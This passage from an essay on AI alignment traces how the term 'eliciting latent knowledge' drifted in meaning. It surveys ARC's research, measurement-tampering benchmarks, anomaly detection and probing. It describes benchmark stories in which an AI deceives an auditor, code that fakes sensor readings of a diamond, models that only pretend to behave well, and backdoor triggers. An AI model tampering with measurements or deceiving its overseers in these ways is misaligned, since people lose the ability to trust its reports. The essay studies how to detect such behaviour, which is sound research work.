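Christiano thought anomaly detection was a better target for experiments than ELK itself, because researchers can study hard versions of anomaly detection, but not of ELK, in existing models. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built tests for the case where someone fakes several measurements at once.

One of their four datasets turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond, and a protector and a robber run code that may change the list. The program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should include the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector rewrites the shine and description measurements so that they always indicate a diamond, and the robber then replaces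 the diamond with an equally hard rock.

The researchers gave each method 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. All three measurements were good in 10,000 of the untrusted programs, but the diamond was gone in 2,000 of those. The researchers withheld the true answers for the untrusted programs. Each method had to turn a model that could predict the measurements into a classifier for whether the diamond was there.

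A classifier that only predicts whether all three measurements will be good fits the trusted programs perfectly. Roger and colleagues scored methods by their AUROC at telling real diamonds from faked ones. Both kinds of program have perfect measurements, so this classifier could do no better than chance. It behaves much like a human simulator, because it reports what a person who saw only the sensors would believe. This makes the test closer to the original problem than the experiments with Bob's errors or Alice's opinions.

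Another dataset consists of stories in which an AI has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories, the AI deceives the auditor instead of making the money. GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged what each check would show and whether the company had the money. The researchers included stories in which the AI earns real money by hacking or forgery, so that a detector can't succeed just by noticing crime.

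Roger and colleagues' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left room for improvement. The tests are easier than the worst case in some ways. The researchers wrote the tampering code by hand, and a programmer who read a whole program could work out whether the diamond was still there. People are also familiar with the idea of an object in a list, so the vault dataset involves no ontology mismatch.

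Attempts to build anomaly detectors for language models have had mixed results. Besides the detector in the quirky models paper, EleutherAI tried several that use a network's mechanisms, but *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none consistently beat methods that used only its activations. Johnston and colleagues concluded that anomaly detection may be effective for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests. These results aren't direct evidence against ARC's plan, because the detectors don't use the kind of explanation ARC is trying to find.

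### What an explanation has to explain

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he described ARC's central conjecture, the no-coincidence principle, that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself, though it may fall short of a proof. ARC hoped the same would hold for neural networks, and that it could train an explanation alongside each model.

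Matolcsi's greatest worry was that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, for reasons that lie in world history. Anyone explaining the model's behaviour has to accept such facts as given. But if they also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, their explanation is useless for detecting a model that is only pretending. He saw no principled way to decide which facts to accept.

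Another obstacle is deciding how to allocate computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A search for the best explanation might use all its computation working out that gravity explains both, and never reach the facts that matter for deception. Limiting the search to what the model has learned would help, but Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define that limit.

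Matolcsi's point about goals applies to the vault. People often explain events by saying that a competent agent wanted them to happen. For example, they expect a shop to have food because its staff want to stock the shelves. Similarly, the diamond might look safe because a competent AI wants the cameras to show a safe diamond. That explanation would hold whether the AI protects the diamond or fakes the picture. Some explanations by goals seem unavoidable in a world full of agents, but Matolcsi didn't know how many ARC could allow.

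He reported that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower. In 2026, someone who had just returned to ARC replied below the post that the plan had changed. ARC now aimed to explain everything about a purely computational system and to accept facts without explanation only when they concerned outside data. Among those facts, it would prefer the simplest. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The writer acknowledged that ARC still had work to do on separating facts about the data from facts about the model. The change makes the plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational problem by saying the behaviour has no explanation.

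### Predicting a network without running it

By then ARC had chosen a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one in a million inputs, a test on 10,000 random inputs will miss it 99% of the time.

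A single artificial neuron illustrates the alternative. Suppose its input follows a standard bell curve, and it outputs the input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Calculus gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without running the neuron on any inputs. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this kind of calculation to whole networks with random weights. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and tracks the distribution of its activations from layer to layer. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are numbers that include the averages, the covariances and, at higher orders, the departures from a bell curve. For a network with *n* neurons in each layer, the time needed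 for a mean squared error of about ε² (ε here is the size of the error) grows as

- *n*²/ε² for random sampling, and
- *n*/ε² for the best version of the algorithm, if ε is small enough.

The proof covers networks of fixed depth and a restricted class of neurons. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms beat sampling at estimating an event's probability over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event became rarer.

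These networks had learned nothing, so they held no knowledge to elicit. A trained network has structure that random weights lack, and ARC's estimators will need information about that structure. An ARC researcher's overview from 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to collect it by observing the network during training. One reason is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. If a network's weights could be scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. With this information, ARC would use the estimators to predict how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that figure. The overview says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of how to turn structure into better estimates.

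Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of this plan. According to the overview, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC has also spent little time recently on what a model should be trained to do, including how to reward an AI for improving the world rather than for making its user think the world has improved. This is very similar to distinguishing keeping the diamond safe from faking the video.

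Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. He considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%, and thinks that if the plan fails, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months. He still believes explanations could help train a model on the causes of what people observe, which would be the step most directly relevant to the missing diamond. ARC hasn't developed that idea much recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

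## Whether the looser meaning helped or harmed alignment research

Five years after the 2021 report, nobody has solved the worst-case problem, and most of the papers that use its name study something easier. The looser meaning may have drawn attention away from the hard problem, or it may have brought in people and tools that the hard problem alone would never have attracted. It may also have made little difference, because the theoretical work had other problems. Researchers have published parts of the arguments for these views, but apparently no full defence of any of them.

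### The case that it did harm

In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), the political scientist Giovanni Sartori distinguished two ways of making a concept cover more cases. Researchers can drop one of its defining features, which he accepted as long as they knew what they had dropped. He objected to conceptual stretching, in which they apply the term to new cases without giving up the features that no longer fit. One of his examples was political participation, which he took to mean people acting of their own accord. He considered it the opposite of mobilisation, in which the authorities set people in motion, so readers would learn very little from a study that counted both as participation.

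By this standard, Christiano and colleagues legitimately used "ELK" without "worst-case" for the broader goal. Researchers begin to stretch the term when they justify a project by pointing to the theft that nobody can detect, then run an experiment that contains no such theft. Readers may credit the experiment with progress on the problem that motivated it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large that mistake can be. Suppose a reader thinks a new probe is equally likely to track the truth, to track what people believe or to track nothing useful. On questions that people can check, a probe of either useful kind has a 90% chance of scoring well, and a useless probe has a 10% chance. If the probe does score well, the probability that it tracks the truth rises from 33% to

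0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ≈ 47%.

A second, independent success raises the probability that the probe tracks truth to 49.7%. Further successes cannot raise it above 50%, because a probe for human belief passes these tests just as often as a probe for truth. The experiments still provide evidence, since they make it much less likely that the probe is useless. But a reader who thinks ELK means accuracy on such questions will expect the probability to keep rising towards 100%.

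The closest thing to a published complaint of this kind concerns contrast-consistent search. One forum reviewer called the 2022 paper's results somewhat overstated. A commenter thought many people had dramatically overrated them, partly because they misunderstood what the researchers had done and partly because they expected the method to work where it doesn't. Another commenter speculated that the paper spread so widely partly because it came out soon after the ELK report, when ELK was still new and exciting. If so, the name did make the experiment seem more important. But Burns and colleagues had explicitly distinguished their problem from ELK, so a careful definition was not enough to prevent the misreading.

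Newcomers can learn about the human simulator from popular sources, so the harm argument is too strong when it also claims that they never do. Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog, explains that an AI trained on correct answers has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling questioners what they already think, and may as well "flip a coin". Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes ELK as getting an AI to report what it knows instead of what it predicts people want to hear. The short description on LessWrong's ELK page leaves out the human simulator, but the page links to at least five posts titled as introductions, summaries or explanations. Readers who learn the term from machine learning papers are worse off, since only five of the fifteen citing papers examined earlier state the problem accurately.

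Friedl and colleagues still used "eliciting latent knowledge" for the original, hard problem in the title of their 2026 impossibility proof. ARC's later titles refer to anomaly detection, sampling and the expected output of networks. If the original problem is now harder to find under the name ELK, this is partly because ARC turned to subproblems with other names.

### What a shared name made possible

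People can also cooperate while understanding a shared term differently. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989) studied such cooperation at a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators, who wanted different things from it. Their maps of California all had the same outline, but the collectors' maps resembled road maps and emphasised trails and campsites, while the biologists' were filled with shaded ecological zones. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own work but stable enough for everyone to recognise.

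ELK has sometimes worked this way. In the discussion below his forum post of December 2022, Burns thought it about 75 to 80% likely that future models will represent truth in a simple way, or that developers could easily modify them to do so. A commenter who argued from the cheating strategies in the 2021 report gave a closely related hypothesis better than even odds, at least until some time after models pass human level, and called testing it a key priority. The commenter reasoned that if a single direction in the activations represents truth, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any way of cheating, so a penalty on complexity would favour the honest reporter. Burns had come to ELK from experiments and the commenter argued from the theory, but they could agree on what an experiment should measure.

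The 2021 report partly supports this kind of cooperation. Christiano and colleagues thought even the simplest approaches to ELK were largely unexplored and could already play a role in practical alignment work. They also argued that theory would help experimenters even if it never produced a worst-case solution, by identifying what to measure and supplying alternatives if existing methods began to fail. However, they expected most experiments on ELK itself to come later. They meant their method to produce a solution that worked on paper and was "therefore ready to start being tested in practice".

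They also hoped that researchers who mainly run experiments would play the builder-breaker game. A few have done so in effect. Farquhar and colleagues responded to contrast-consistent search much as a breaker would. They described a probe that satisfies the training loss but tracks something other than truth, then produced one in a real model. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same with a probe for "true and commonly believed". The report's way of arguing seems to have been more useful to later research than the name was.

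Christiano was much more explicit about his interest in experiments by 25 November 2022, when he published his post on anomaly detection. Although ARC was concentrating on theory, he was "very excited about empirical work", which might clarify how to reach a full solution or produce something that worked on realistic networks even without a full solution. He argued that interpretability researchers need practical tasks to tell whether they are making progress, and he proposed several.

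In one of them, an attacker builds a backdoor into a model by training it to behave normally except when a hidden trigger appears, and a defender has to recognise inputs that contain the trigger. In the hard version, the defender must commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to build the backdoor. The attacker then acts as the breaker, so the experiment keeps some of the worst-case standard. Christiano wrote that if defenders could reliably win, that would be meaningful evidence that people can distinguish between different mechanisms inside a model.

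Another task uses the Game of Life, in which a glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart along a diagonal, so a glider that passes the first reaches the second 200 steps later. In every training example where the sensors fire 200 steps apart, a single glider has set off both. The method then has to recognise new cases where two separate gliders happen to arrive with the same timing. These cases resemble the diamond that appears safe for an abnormal reason.

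ARC expected this task to be easy as a test of ELK, because there was very little reason to think that a model would learn the human simulator more readily than the direct translator. Training a classifier to distinguish the two cases should therefore work. Anomaly detection looked much harder because it learns only from the normal cases, and ARC thought a solution using it was fairly likely to carry over to more difficult versions of ELK. Success on this task would therefore be little evidence of progress on ELK unless the method had learned only from normal cases.

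In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Johnston and colleagues credited the idea to Christiano and tested it on modified versions of the quirky datasets. The idea appealed to them because it might provide a warning signal without requiring people to understand all of a model's reasoning. A testbed built under a looser definition of ELK thus helped researchers examine a proposal from the theorists. It is harder to find an experimental result that changed the theory, and ARC has since mostly set anomaly detection aside.

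The claim that a broad label attracted researchers has weaker support. The best evidence that ELK attracted anyone is ARC's prize contest of early 2022, which received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to Longterm Wiki. But that contest was about the worst-case problem, and ARC judged proposals by looking for counterexamples, so it shows that the strict version could draw many entrants.

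The label is also hard to credit for the monitors that Anthropic now runs on its own models. These grew out of interpretability research, where researchers had their own reasons to read what a network represents and would probably have built similar tools under another name. The quirky models are a better example of the label's influence, since Mallen and colleagues presented them as an extension of the 2021 report.

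### Did probing displace the theory?

The order of events counts against the simplest version of the harm argument. Christiano wrote on 25 November 2022 that, over the previous year, ARC had come to focus "almost entirely" on examining the reasons for a reporter's consistency. The paper on contrast-consistent search, the first well-known attempt to probe for latent knowledge in the looser sense, did not appear until December, so it can't have caused that change.

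This does not settle whether probing drew away people outside ARC. The dates of the 109 posts on LessWrong's page roughly indicate how much attention ELK received there.

| Period | What happened | Posts listed | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2021 to March 2022 | The report and the prize contest | 27 | About 8 |
| April to November 2022 | ARC turns to anomaly detection | 24 | 3 |
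| December 2022 | The paper on contrast-consistent search | 8 | 8 |
| 2023 | Critics respond to the paper | 20 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | | 11 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | | 14 | 1.2 |

(The other five posts are from the first months of 2026.)

The number of tagged posts fell most in spring 2022, after ARC had announced the prize results and well before the probing paper. It rose again in December, when four of the eight posts were about the new paper and three were by Christiano on ARC's own research. In 2023, at least eight of the 20 posts were about contrast-consistent search or criticism of it. Probing therefore took up a growing share of the discussion as the discussion shrank. Without probing, the discussion might have shrunk more slowly, or it might have shrunk faster, since the critics gave people something to write about. These figures are only weak evidence of where researchers spent their time, because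 forum users choose the tags and a post is not a research project.

The theory also had difficulties that the looser meaning could not have caused. In November 2022 ARC still lacked an adequate definition of an explanation, which its whole approach required. Christiano thought finding explanations would be quite difficult and might well be impossible, through this plan or any other. He also described cases where ARC's methods failed and where gradient descent might be unable to learn an honest reporter even from correct labels. If such cases are real, every approach to ELK has to deal with them.

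The report's forecasts also help show whether the theory slowed unexpectedly. Christiano and colleagues were hopeful that, by the end of 2022, they would either be much closer to a solution or clearly understand what made the problem difficult. Christiano's own estimates were perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. The report notes that its authors held different views. They were also unsure how much of the problem they had found, since ontology identification (matching an AI's concepts to human ones) might have been half of the remaining difficulty or only a twentieth.

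By late 2022 ARC could reasonably have claimed the second kind of progress. It had reduced a broad question to three narrower tasks: defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them automatically. Nobody had set a standard for whether this counted as major progress, but Christiano wrote that if the approach failed only at the last task, ARC would have turned ELK into a purely algorithmic problem.

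The lack of a solution since then is only modest evidence that none exists. Start from Christiano's even odds, and suppose that if a solution exists, people had a 30% chance of finding it by now. The probability that one exists then falls to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

The 30% is invented, but the example shows that someone who took the original forecast seriously should not have been surprised that the problem was still open in 2026, even if nothing had distracted researchers from it.

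This makes the third view the most plausible account of what happened at ARC, but it is less convincing for the whole field. Only a few people have worked on the theory, so losing even two or three potential recruits could have mattered, and we can't identify people who never joined from publication dates. A survey asking alignment researchers how they first heard of ELK and why they chose their current projects would be better evidence than the order in which papers were published.

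### Which meaning prizes and research agendas use

If funders or research groups adopted the looser definition, it could affect what people work on even when individual papers are careful. The available documents are few and don't all agree. ARC used the strict sense in its January 2022 prize announcement. EleutherAI credits ARC with the problem on its undated project page but uses the broad sense, in which the problem is that people can't be sure of getting out information that a system has and they don't. This sense doesn't require a method that works however training has shaped the system.

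Anthropic's researchers have used another name for some closely related work. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an algorithm that searches for mutually predictable labels as a way of "eliciting skills from pretrained language models". That phrase refers to capabilities, although in one of the tests a model judges common misconceptions.

The most careful wording comes from a forecasting question, *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*. It lists separate ways the answer could be no. Someone could find a solution to "worst-case ELK" that is fairly easy to use. Someone could show conclusively that ELK is easy in practice and will stay easy up to at least superhuman AI. Or researchers could find a much simpler subproblem that is enough for alignment and turn to that instead. Forecasters therefore have to distinguish the strict problem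 from the practical one.

These documents include no calls for grant applications from 2025 or 2026, so they don't show what funders now mean by the term.

### Remedies and what they would cost

The easiest remedy is to write "worst-case ELK" when discussing the worst-case problem. The 2021 report already contains the phrase, and the forecasting question shows that the phrase still works. This helps only if authors also stop using plain "ELK" for both meanings.

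Some forum users call the experimental work "average-case ELK", but an average depends on which cases go into it. If one plan in 1,000 involved tampering that nobody could detect, a human simulator would look nearly perfect, because it would still be right about the diamond 99.9% of the time. The SmartVault's search makes this worse because it looks for plans that get high ratings, and undetectable tampering is one way to get them. Most of the experiments include no such cases, so "average-case" makes them sound closer to the original problem than they are. "ELK on questions with known answers" would be a more accurate name, though a clumsier one.

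Replacing the name altogether makes the meaning more precise. Readers can tell from "secret elicitation" that a model is withholding something, and few would mistake it for the worst-case problem. But related work becomes harder to find, especially if authors also drop the citations, as Cywiński and colleagues did. Burns led the work on contrast-consistent search, was the first author of the weak-to-strong paper and co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation*. Someone who followed only the phrase "latent knowledge" would miss the later two projects, although all three study how to get true answers without reliable supervision. Tags can partly solve this problem. LessWrong's page on ELK lists Filan's Ancient Greek challenge even though its title refers to unsupervised elicitation.

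A more reliable remedy is for researchers to state which conditions their experiment meets, whatever they call it. Star and Griesemer describe a similar practice at Berkeley's museum, which gave collectors standard forms for recording what they had caught, where and when. The biologists could then use the trappers' specimens even if the trappers didn't share their theories. For the quirky models, three sentences would be enough. The first would say that the probes had no answers to the hard questions or to any of Bob's. The second would say that the competing false answer was what the model tells Bob, which a well-informed person wouldn't believe. The third would say that the researchers had planted the errors themselves and that every question used familiar concepts.

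Listing which conditions an experiment meets takes little space, but researchers would have to agree on the conditions, and the five used here are one interpretation of a long document. Some entries would be matters of judgement. Reviewers might also start treating the list as a score and reject useful early experiments for meeting only two of the five conditions, even though experimenters have good reasons to begin with easy cases.

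Authors could instead report their results alongside the score that a human simulator would get on the same test. On the sensor datasets of Roger and colleagues, a simulator of someone who believes the measurements scores no better than chance, so a good result rules it out. On the quirky arithmetic questions, a simulator of a well-informed person would score 100%, so even a perfect result does not rule it out. Authors would have to specify which person is being simulated, because a simulator of someone who checks for every known software flaw may pass a test that a simulator of a casual onlooker would fail.
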